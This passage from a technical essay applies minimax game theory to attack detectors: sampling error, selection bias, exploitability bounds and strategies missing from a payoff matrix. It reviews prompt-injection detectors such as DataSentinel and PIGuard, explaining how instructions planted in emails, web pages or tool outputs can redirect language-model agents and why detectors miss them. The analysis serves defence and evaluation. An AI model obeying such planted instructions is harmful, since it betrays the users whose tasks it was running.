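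*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Pérolat and colleagues, 2018) proves the matching result for any number of players, whether or not their interests are opposed. An equilibrium of the estimated game is a 2ε-equilibrium of the true game, so no player can gain more than 2ε by changing strategy alone. Exact equilibria are more fragile, and *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) points out that small changes to the payoffs can create or remove them.

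A defender who wants every policy that might be right can look for all the 2ε-equilibria of the estimated game. According to *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, a survey by Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), this set includes every true equilibrium, and everything in it is at worst a 4ε-equilibrium of the true game. The set would be wide for the message filter, as it should be when the data don't distinguish 17% from 44%.

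### How large the sampling error is

An error of 0.03 is optimistic for most tests. If 41 of 100 reworded attempts succeed, the standard error of the bypass rate is √(0.41 × 0.59/100), or about 0.05, so the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 51%.

Errors in the false-positive rate look smaller, but the loss multiplies them by λ. If the filter flags 20 of 1,000 innocent messages, the rate of 2% has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. This adds 0.009 to the uncertainty in the loss when λ = 2, and 0.09 when λ = 20. The same error appears in every row of a threshold's column, so it can't average out over the attacker's strategies. For the same reason, it doesn't change the defender's mixture as long as the support stays the same, and neither does a change in λ. Most defenders have plenty of innocent messages to test, so this error is the easier one to reduce.

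If the defender tests 100 attempts of each strategy, records whether each one would succeed at each threshold, and knows the false-positive rates exactly, a standard approximation gives a standard error of about 0.03 for the game's value, 0.40, and about 0.19 for the strict threshold's share of the defender's mix, 0.33. In about 7% of such tests, disguised attacks would appear to do more damage than reworded ones at the medium threshold, and the solution would usually be to use the medium threshold alone.

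The gain from mixing is also hard to establish. It is the loss from reworded attacks at the medium threshold minus the mixture's highest loss against any attack strategy. If disguised attacks cause that highest loss, the gain of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.066. The defender would need about 700 attempts of each strategy to reduce the standard error to 0.025, half the gain.

Guarantees that cover every cell at once need still more data. The simplest rule in the survey by Wellman and colleagues uses Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on the range of the measurements. To have 95% confidence that all K estimated rates are within ε, the defender needs

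ln(2K/0.05)/(2ε²)

attempts per rate. For the filter's nine bypass rates and ε = 0.05, that is about 1,180 attempts. With 100 attempts, the guarantee is only ±0.17. The survey also describes rules based on Bennett's inequality, which take the variance into account and need fewer samples when it is low, as it is for bypass rates near 0 or 1.

These guarantees are often much too cautious. In their survey, Wellman and colleagues work through a small auction game in which 20 samples per cell give an error bound of about 5.6 units, too large to be useful given the size of the game's payoffs. They then use the bootstrap, which imitates rerunning the experiment by resampling the existing data with replacement. Across 50 games rebuilt this way, the most a player could gain by leaving the estimated equilibrium averaged 0.24, and was 0.72 at the 95% level. In the true game it was 0.01. One lucky example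 is weak evidence, but the survey also cites work by Wiedenbeck and others in which bootstrap estimates of this kind were often well calibrated.

With too few samples, an analysis can also find equilibria that don't exist. The same survey reports a test on 100 random auction games, each with 27 combinations of bidding strategies. With 100 samples per combination, many combinations falsely appeared to be approximate equilibria. These false equilibria steadily disappeared as the number of samples per combination rose to 1,000.

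Better-designed tests can substitute for larger ones. In a simulated supply-chain game where each run took seven hours of computing, researchers adjusted the results for how favourable customer demand had been in each run, which cut the amount of simulation needed by up to half. A defender testing attacks could likewise adjust the results if one strategy's batch happened to include more scams that easily get past the filter.

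### Choosing and scoring on the same data

Standard errors don't account for the bias from choosing a policy on the same data used to score it. Suppose ten thresholds all have a true worst-case loss of 0.45, and the defender measures each on a separate batch with a standard error of 0.05. If the defender picks the threshold with the lowest measured loss and reports that measurement, the reported loss will average about 0.37, which is 0.08 below the true value.

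Picking the row with the highest measured loss tends to overestimate the loss. If three attacker strategies each cause a true loss of 0.40, and the defender measures each with the same amount of error, the highest measurement will average about 0.44. A minimax calculation takes both a maximum and a minimum, so the reported value can be too low or too high.

A mixture is chosen to make the estimated losses from rewording and disguising equal, so if the estimates are wrong, the actual losses can differ without the solution showing it. If the middle row is correct in the table where all three values were 0.400, a defender who measured the numbers in the top row would use strict 17% of the time and report a loss of 0.40, but would lose 0.425 to attackers who reworded. A defender who measured the numbers in the bottom row would use strict 44% of the time and also report 0.40, but would lose 0.417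 to disguised attacks. Both defenders underestimate their losses, even though their errors are in opposite directions.

The remedy is to choose the policy on one batch of attacks and score it on another. The second batch gives an unbiased estimate of each row's loss under the chosen policy, and the largest of these estimates will, on average, match or overstate the worst-case loss. Splitting a small batch makes both halves noisier, but this seems worthwhile when somebody will rely on the reported figure.

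A related bias appears when the tester uses early results to choose which cells to measure more. An ordinary confidence interval is calculated for a sample size fixed in advance, so it is too narrow if the tester stops when the results look good. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) uses intervals that remain valid at every sample size simultaneously and are only slightly wider.

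### Which errors matter

Lanier and colleagues study games whose payoffs come from a simulator. Each cell of the payoff matrix pairs one attack policy with one defence policy and takes many simulator runs to measure, so they want to measure only the cells that matter and predict the rest with a trained model. The standard upper bound on exploitability, twice the largest payoff error, is nearly useless here because the largest errors are in cells they chose not to measure.

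Their alternative weights each error by the probability that the opponent makes the choice in question. They derive a chain of limits, each at least as tight as the last. The message filter can illustrate it. Suppose the defender's matrix is right except that reworded attacks at medium really cause a loss of 0.48 instead of 0.45, and the two sides play the mixtures from the estimated matrix:

| Limit on exploitability | How it treats the error of 0.03 | Result |
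|---|---|---|
| Standard | Doubles the largest error in any cell | 0.06 |
| Weighted | Averages errors over the opponent's mixture, then doubles the largest average | 0.04 |
| Two-term | Adds the largest weighted average to the average error under both mixtures, without doubling | 0.03 |
| Signed | As above, but lets overestimates and underestimates cancel | 0.01 |

The true exploitability is 0.01. The weighted limit is 0.04 because the defender uses the medium threshold two thirds of the time, which makes the average error in the reworded row 0.02. If the same error were in the cell for plain attacks at the lenient threshold, the standard limit would still be 0.06 and the other three would be zero.

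That cell is the only one of the filter's nine that can't affect exploitability. Attackers might switch to any strategy, so the defender needs accurate losses for every strategy at the thresholds in use. The defender also needs every threshold's loss against the strategies in use, to find out whether another threshold would be better. If k of n thresholds and l of m strategies are in use, the defender needs nl + mk − kl accurate cells. With 100 thresholds, 20 strategies and three of each in use, that is 351 of 2,000 cells. A defender who cares only about the worst-case loss of a chosen policy needs even fewer, because the thresholds outside that policy don't matter.

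Lanier and colleagues tested the limits in 240 runs on three synthetic games, each with 21 policies per side. Every limit held in every run, after they allowed for the small error left by their equilibrium solver. The signed limit was four to six times tighter than the standard one, depending on the game. Weighting alone accounts for roughly a factor of two, and the rest comes from counting the pair's own error separately and letting errors cancel.

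Computing these limits requires the true matrix. The paper's conclusion says that its bounds need no access to the true payoffs, but its analysis describes the tight ones as diagnostics that nobody can use as certificates. The version that a defender can compute assumes the best possible payoff in every unmeasured cell and adds a margin for noise. On the synthetic games, its upper bounds on exploitability ranged from 0.52 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the true values averaged between 0.02 and 0.06. The noise margin made up nearly 0.5 of that gap because each pairing was run only four times. The researchers calculate that certifying exploitability of at most 0.05 in one of the easier games would take 408 runs for each of 80 cells, about 18 times as many runs as measuring the whole matrix four times.

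The sampling method did better than its certificate. It scores each unmeasured cell by how often the likely equilibria use it and how uncertain the model's prediction is. It then measures the highest-scoring cells, plus some chosen at random in case the model's predictions are wrong where its estimated uncertainty is low. In two synthetic games where both sides kept adding policies, it ended with exploitability of 0.024 and 0.082, while the best competing method with the same budget reached 0.091 and 0.222. Measuring every cell took three times as many runs and gave 0.036 and 0.045, so sampling did not noticeably worsen the result in the first game but did in the second.

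The researchers also used two cyber-defence simulators. CyGym models an attacker taking over the machines in a network. The Agentic Network Security Game, which they built, replaces the machines with language-model agents that an attacker can subvert through planted instructions. In each, the method started with most of the matrix already measured and 11 or 13 cells remaining. It reached its lowest exploitability after measuring one more cell, while rival methods needed more, and some needed most of the remaining cells. In CyGym, choosing cells at random worked about as well if the model still predicted the unmeasured ones, so most of the improvement came from the predictions. The choice of cells mattered in the agent game, where random selection needed four cells to reach the same exploitability.

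Those tests are small, with six or seven policies per side, and they measure exploitability only against policies already in the pool. On a third simulator, Cyberwheel, all the methods that sampled any cells did about equally well, because the noise was larger than the differences between cells. The saving is even smaller for a threshold problem, since one batch of attacks fills a whole row. The advice on where to add attempts still applies. In the message filter, more reworded and disguised attempts would improve the answer most, while plain attacks need only enough attempts to confirm that they stay well below the value of the game.

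### Reporting an analysis

A reader who sees only "use strict one third of the time, expected loss 0.40" can't tell which parts to trust. The steps below produce a fuller report, using the message filter's figures as an example.

1. Give the inputs. These are the bypass and false-positive rates with the number of attempts and innocent messages behind each, the range of λ that the owner considers plausible, and the list of evasion strategies, since no figure in the report covers a strategy that isn't on it.
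2. Give the breakpoints in λ and the cost of being on the wrong side of them. The one-third mixture is optimal from 0.5 to 3.5. At λ = 4 it loses 0.017 more than the best policy, and at λ = 20 it loses 0.59 more.
3. Give the weight of each cell and the margin before an unused choice comes into play. If the margin is smaller than the sampling error, run more tests before settling on a policy.
4. Show how much the policy varies. Resample the attempts, keeping each attempt's results at all thresholds together, solve the game again, and repeat this several hundred times. If the share of strict ranges from almost nothing to 70%, round it to something convenient and say so.
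5. Fix the policy and score it on fresh data. Report the loss against every strategy and an upper limit that covers all the rows at once.
6. Score the simplest alternatives on the same fresh data. For the filter these are medium alone and no filter at all.

If the filter's owner tested the filter on 1,000 fresh attempts of each strategy and 10,000 innocent messages, and the results matched the matrix, the owner could report a worst-case loss of 0.40 for the mixture, with an upper 95% limit of about 0.43. The measured loss for medium alone would be 0.45. With only 100 attempts of each strategy, the mixture's upper limit would be about 0.49, and the owner would have no good evidence that randomising was better than leaving the filter at medium.

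## What can sensitivity analysis not show about adaptive attackers?

Sensitivity analysis varies the numbers in the payoff matrix but not the list of evasion strategies, and the minimax guarantee covers only the strategies on that list. An adaptive attacker may find an unlisted strategy, and varying the existing payoffs can't show how much damage that strategy would do.

### A strategy that nobody listed

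Suppose attackers find a fourth way to present an attack, with bypass rates of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 at the three thresholds. Adding the false-positive burdens gives the matrix a new row:

| Defender's loss | Strict | Medium | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| Reworded | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Disguised | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| New | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The one-third mixture keeps the loss to 0.40 against the first three strategies. Against the new strategy, the defender loses 0.79 × 1/3 + 0.64 × 2/3 = 0.69, and the share of attacks that succeed doubles from 29% to 58%.

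The sensitivity analysis would not have revealed this. If every loss in the old matrix were uncertain by 0.05, the value would lie between 0.35 and 0.45. More testing would have narrowed the range around 0.40, making the result look even more reliable.

The enlarged game has a saddle point at the medium threshold. The new row's smallest loss is 0.64, which is also the largest loss in the medium column, so the defender should stop mixing thresholds and always use medium. Switching removes only 0.05 of the extra 0.29 in loss. Mixing, which used to reduce the defender's loss by 0.05, now increases it by the same amount, because the new attack gets past the strict threshold more than half the time and strict flags six times as many innocent messages as medium.

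A real detector's miss rate can change just as much when someone adds a row for another type of attack. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for Gemini missed rewritten requests more than four times as often as short direct ones, so testing only direct requests would have given a precise miss rate for those requests but one far too low for rewritten ones.

### Why the value is a lower bound

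A new row adds a constraint to the defender's linear program. It can rule out some solutions but can't create any, so the value either stays the same or rises. The value of a finite matrix is therefore a lower bound on what the defender will lose to attackers who are free to use other strategies as well. (This assumes that the cells are accurate, that attackers really can use the listed strategies, and that no better threshold is missing.)

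A new attack strategy raises the value exactly when it does more than 0.40 damage against the one-third mixture, because that mixture is the only optimal policy in the original game. Since the average burden is about 0.107, the attack's average bypass rate must be above 29.3%. Anyone looking for a missing row can therefore look for an attack that exceeds this rate and ignore the rest of the matrix.

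The matrix gives no useful upper bound on the defender's loss. If an attack always worked, the defender's loss would be 1.04 at the medium threshold, compared with 1 with the filter off. Without some assumption about unlisted strategies, the defender knows only that the true value lies between 0.40 and 1.

The defender can add a row for an invented attack and solve the game again, as in the example above. This is a sensible way to find out how bad a new attack of a given strength would be. It doesn't show whether such an attack exists, and the result depends entirely on the bypass rates the defender made up.

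### Searching for the missing rows

A better approach is to look for new attacks and add the ones that work. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) automate this, extending the double-oracle method to games with too many strategies to search exhaustively. As Lanier and colleagues describe it, each strategy is a whole trained program, or policy, and each side trains a new one against the other's current mixture of policies instead of computing an exact best response.

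The search stops when neither new policy does better than the existing mixture. If training always found the best possible response, stopping would prove that the mixtures were an equilibrium of the full game, including strategies that nobody had thought of. In practice, each training run has a limited budget, so stopping proves only that the latest runs found nothing better.

If the search always finds an attack whose damage is within δ of the maximum, and it stops at a loss of 0.40, the worst-case loss is at most 0.40 + δ. But nobody knows δ. If the new strategy above exists and the search misses it, δ is at least 0.29, and the defender gets the same search result as if the filter were secure.

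The process stops when the attacker finds no better attack. A weak attacker therefore ends it sooner, and the reported loss is lower than a strong attacker would have produced. Early convergence is a reason to check how well the attacker searches, even though it can look like success.

The defender can test a search for new attacks by hiding a known attack and seeing whether the search finds it again. If the defender deletes the row for disguised attacks, the best policy against the remaining rows is to always use the strict threshold, for a loss of 0.30. A competent search should then find disguised attacks, which would raise the loss to 0.50. A search that fails this test is too weak to rely on. Passing is weaker evidence that a search is good, because the next attack may not resemble the old ones.

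When the defender sets a single threshold, only the attackers' strategies need a search of this kind, because the defender can list every threshold that matters. Lanier and colleagues' limits on exploitability cannot replace the search, because they cover only the policies already in the pool.

### A detector for false traffic reports

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* applies PSRO to navigation apps. An attacker who feeds an app false travel times can send drivers onto slow routes. Somebody once made Google Maps show a traffic jam by pulling a cart full of phones down a street. The defender sees recent reported travel times for every road and decides at each step whether to raise an alert. A correct alert stops the attack for the rest of the simulation.

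The method begins with an attacker who does nothing and a defender who never raises an alert. It then alternately trains an attacker against the current mixture of detectors and a detector against the current mixture of attackers. The researchers tested the result on two artificial road networks and on a model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 24 junctions and 76 road segments.

The trained attacker caused between 11% and 22% more total travel time than the best simpler attack. Against the trained attacker, the trained detector did 4%, 34% and 14% better on the three networks than the best alternative defence. It also held up against two attacks that were not used in its training, the result most relevant to missing rows.

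Those two attacks were easy tests, though, because neither responds to the detector. One spreads false delays in proportion to traffic, and the other adds random delays to part of the network. A harder test would train a new attacker against the finished detector, using a different method or a larger budget.

The search also covered only part of the threat model, which allows false travel times to be higher or lower than the true ones. The trained attacker could only make them higher, so the search excluded a large class of permitted attacks, and more rounds would never have found them.

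The researchers acknowledge that double oracle is guaranteed to converge only with exact best responses. They say theirs converged within a few rounds in practice, but either a strong detector or a weak attacker would produce that result. The size of the benefit is also unclear, because in the results section the detector limits the departure from normal travel time "by" 24% to 38%, while in the conclusion it limits it "to" 34%. "By" describes how much delay the detector prevents, and "to" describes how much remains.

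### DataSentinel

Prompt injection is an attack on programs that use a language model to process outside text, such as web pages or emails. The attacker plants instructions in that text, and the model may follow them instead of doing what the user asked. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) train a detector for these attacks by minimax optimisation.

The detector is a second language model with a simple task. The program gives it a secret key, tells it to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, and then adds the text under test. The model repeats the key if the text contains no instructions, but it may follow planted instructions instead. If the key is missing from the model's output, the program flags the text. An easily misled model is useful here, so the researchers train the detector to be more vulnerable to planted instructions than an ordinary model.

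The training has an attacker's half and a defender's half. A simulated attacker looks for planted text that misleads the main model while the detector still repeats the key. The detector then trains on those attacks together with clean text. In outline, the researchers look for the detector that minimises

(the attacker's best average score against it) + β × (its average error on clean text).

β is a weight similar to λ, but it multiplies a training error instead of a count of false alarms, so nobody can calculate it from costs. The researchers set it to 1 and found that a wide range of values worked. They used three rounds because the error rates were close to zero after more than two rounds.

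DataSentinel's training resembles the threshold game but lacks its guarantees. The defender in the threshold game averages over a few fixed columns, so linear programming can solve the game exactly. DataSentinel's defender adjusts a language model's parameters, and neither half of the problem can practically be solved exactly. To save computing time, the training attacker also had to use a single piece of connecting text for all the examples in a round, although the threat model lets attackers change anything in the document.

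In the original tests, DataSentinel flagged at most 1% of clean texts on any of seven tasks, and missed at most 7% of attacks from nine existing methods. Each task had only 100 clean texts, so even a task with no false alarms could have a true false-alarm rate of about 3%.

The researchers also tested attacks they had designed with knowledge of the detector. On six tasks, the detector missed at most 6% of these attacks. On the same tasks, a version trained without the simulated attacker missed 16% to 43% of the strongest kind, which is good evidence that the game improved the detector.

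On the seventh task, DataSentinel missed 87% of attacks. The attacker wanted the main model to perform the user's own task, judging whether a text was positive or negative, but get the wrong answer. An attacker can do this by altering the text without planting any instructions, so a detector that looks for instructions has little to find. Liu and colleagues state that they expected this weakness. In terms of the payoff matrix, they trained the detector only against rows that contained instructions, which left out the row for attacks that don't need them.

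### Later tests of DataSentinel

Four later papers tested DataSentinel on other material. *PromptSleuth* (2025), which proposes a rival detector, used its own benchmark and AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks for language-model agents. *AlignSentinel* (2026), which also proposes a rival detector, separated direct injection, where the planted instructions arrive in the user's own prompt, from indirect injection, where they arrive in outside material. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used long documents such as research papers and email threads. It shares four authors with DataSentinel, so it isn't an independent test, but those four had no obvious reason to understate their earlier detector's performance.

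| Test | False-positive rate | Share of attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests, existing attacks | 0–0.01 | 0–0.07 |
| *PromptSleuth*, AgentDojo | 0.0001 | 0.49 |
| *PromptSleuth*, own benchmark | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| *AlignSentinel*, direct injection | 0.18–0.66 | 0.31–0.73 |
| *AlignSentinel*, indirect injection | 0–0.48 | 0–0.31 |
| *LongPIBench*, long documents | 0.54–1.00 | 0–0.14 |

The fourth paper, *WAInjectBench* (2025), was more favourable to DataSentinel. This benchmark for web-browsing agents ranks it as one of the two best single detectors of planted text, with consistently low false-positive rates. DataSentinel's detection rate still varied widely between kinds of attack.

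The makers of PromptSleuth, a rival detector, have a reason to choose tests that it passes, so the exact figures deserve some suspicion. But *PromptSleuth* also reports that DataSentinel made no errors on the benchmark published with DataSentinel, which suggests that they ran the detector properly. Together, the tests make it hard to believe that DataSentinel's original error rates apply much beyond the original kind of data.

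DataSentinel failed in two ways. On AgentDojo, it almost never raised a false alarm but missed half the attacks, the pattern we would expect if the payoff matrix lacked a row for an attacker strategy. On long documents, it caught nearly all attacks but also flagged most innocent documents. With λ = 2, false-positive rates of 0.54 to 1.00 give burdens of 1.08 to 2.00, so the defender would do better with no detector. This second failure arose because the false-positive rate was originally measured on much shorter texts, not because of a new evasion strategy.

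Liu and colleagues warned in 2025 that DataSentinel can raise false alarms because it looks for any instruction, including harmless ones that users write to explain how to handle the data. This may explain some of the false positives in the direct injection tests, where users' prompts contain many instructions.

### Known attacks in an unfamiliar setting

An attack can act like a new row in the payoff matrix even if the defender has seen its exact words. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026, not the Liu who worked on DataSentinel) tested fifteen other prompt-injection detectors, setting each one's threshold to flag 1% of innocent inputs. The inputs included BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, and software tool outputs from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks.

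The detector PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks in the BIPIA benchmark and 2% of those in AgentDojo. Another detector, Prismor, caught 72% in AgentDojo and 15% in τ-bench. The detectors' rankings on BIPIA were almost unrelated to their rankings on AgentDojo, with a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

PIGuard's published training data helps to explain this. It contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu placed in the τ-bench outputs, but only as short, standalone prompts. PIGuard caught 52% of the attacks it had seen and 56% of those it hadn't when they appeared inside tool outputs. The detector that did best on both sets of agent tasks had trained on inputs with a similar form, and Liu found no attack text from any of the benchmarks in its published data that could be searched. A row labelled "known injection attacks" is therefore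 too vague to have one bypass rate, and needs to specify where the attack appears as well as what it says.

False-positive rates were more consistent. The detectors' ranking on innocent AgentDojo outputs predicted their ranking on τ-bench fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67. Their rates on ordinary prose predicted both poorly. At its default setting, ProtectAI v2 flagged about 1% of emails and 30% of innocent AgentDojo outputs. Because one flagged output stops the whole task, it would have stopped 69% of innocent tasks.

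Every attack in this study was fixed in advance. Liu therefore calls the detection rates upper bounds, since attackers who target a particular detector would lower them. Each threshold was also chosen on the same innocent inputs used for scoring, which slightly inflates the detectors' measured performance.

Human testers can search for attacks more freely than a trained attacker can. The testers Anthropic invited to attack its classifiers could invent new attacks, so their limited success is better evidence of robustness than a score on a fixed benchmark of old ones. But they stopped when they ran out of time or patience, so their failure to find stronger attacks bounds the worst case no better than a failed attempt to train an attacker does.

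### Guarantees that go beyond a list

Some mathematical results cover every possible input but rely on a strong assumption. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) train one language model to rewrite harmful requests and another to respond safely, updating each in turn while the other stays fixed. They prove that in equilibrium the defender responds safely to every prompt, including those the attacker never uses.

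The attacker chooses a prompt, and the defender sees it and replies. In equilibrium, the defender must give the best possible reply to every prompt. Every prompt has a refusal or other fallback that counts as safe, and the best reply must score at least as well as that fallback. In this model, any reply that scores this well is safe by definition, so the defender's equilibrium reply is always safe.

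The theorem assumes a defender who already gives the best reply to every prompt. Such a defender must be able to tell which prompts are harmful, and detectors exist because nobody can do this reliably. Wen and colleagues say that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable, so their training only approximates it. The theorem then no longer guarantees a safe reply to a prompt that training didn't cover. The alternating training may still be useful for finding new attacks. Their attacker started from examples of 20 rewriting strategies, and they report that it later combined them in new ways.

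Another approach is to define a set of changes an attacker might make to an input and bound the effect of all of them at once, rather than list individual attacks. Cakiroglu and colleagues use the set of all videos in which each pixel differs from the original by at most a fixed number of brightness steps. Whether a fake stays flagged then depends on how far its score is above the threshold and on the attack's reach, which is the furthest any change in the set can move the score.

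For a guarantee, the defender needs an upper bound on the reach. Cakiroglu and colleagues measured it by searching for damaging changes, which gives only a lower bound because a better search might find a worse change. Their detector still flagged 66.8% of fakes when the search could alter each pixel by two steps, compared with at most 28.9% for published detectors. This is encouraging, but the share that would stay flagged under every allowed change could be lower than 66.8%.

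The same paper also gives a true guarantee for a quantity that some video detectors use. To save space, video software records each block of pixels as a reference to the most similar block in the previous frame, measuring similarity by the average difference between the blocks' pixels. If an attacker can change every pixel in both frames by at most ε, that average can change by at most 2ε. The best match can therefore get worse by up to 2ε while the runner-up gets better by up to 2ε, so if the best match leads by more than 4ε, the attacker can't change which block is chosen.

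This argument is sound and needs no list of attacks or search, but it protects very little of the input. To withstand changes of one brightness step, the best match needs a lead of more than four steps, but the median lead was between 0.15 and 0.34. Only 5% to 11% of blocks were safe.

A guarantee from sensitivity analysis covers only the set of changes that was analysed. A bound on the effect of small pixel changes doesn't apply to a fake from a new video generator, which differs from the old fakes in nearly every pixel. Written messages are harder to cover, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. For a message filter, there may be no set of changes that is both small enough to analyse and large enough to include what scammers do.

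Where a bound exists, the defender can add it to the payoff matrix as a single row for "any change within the set", using the highest bypass rate that the proof allows at each threshold. The minimax guarantee then covers all of the infinitely many attacks inside the set, but attacks outside it need their own rows.

### What an incomplete matrix can still establish

The finite matrix is useful for ranking the threats the defender knows about. If a better detector stopped all disguised attacks, the value of the original game would fall from 0.40 to 0.30. Stopping all reworded attacks would lower it to 0.35, and stopping plain attacks wouldn't change it. A team with time for only one improvement should therefore start with disguised attacks. But the ranking depends on which attacks are in the matrix. Once the new strategy is added, stopping any of the other three doesn't lower the value, because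 the new strategy alone keeps it at 0.64.

The matrix also shows which thresholds the defender can drop, and this conclusion mostly holds for new attacks. A stricter threshold never lets through more of the same attack, so medium's bypass rate is no higher than lenient's for any strategy, listed or not, and its burden is only 0.03 higher. Choosing medium over lenient can therefore raise the defender's loss by at most 0.03 against an unforeseen attack, while it lowers the loss by 0.47 against plain attacks. Choosing strict over medium is riskier, since it could raise the loss by up to 0.20.

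The matrix is more reliable when it shows that a loss is too high than when it shows that a loss is acceptable. If attackers reword half their messages and disguise the rest, the defender loses at least 0.40 at every listed threshold, and discovering more attacker strategies can't reduce that. An owner who can tolerate a loss of only 0.30 can therefore stop adjusting these three settings. They should still check some intermediate thresholds, because leaving out a threshold can make the loss look too high. If those don't help, the owner needs a better detector or a way to limit the harm a successful message can do.
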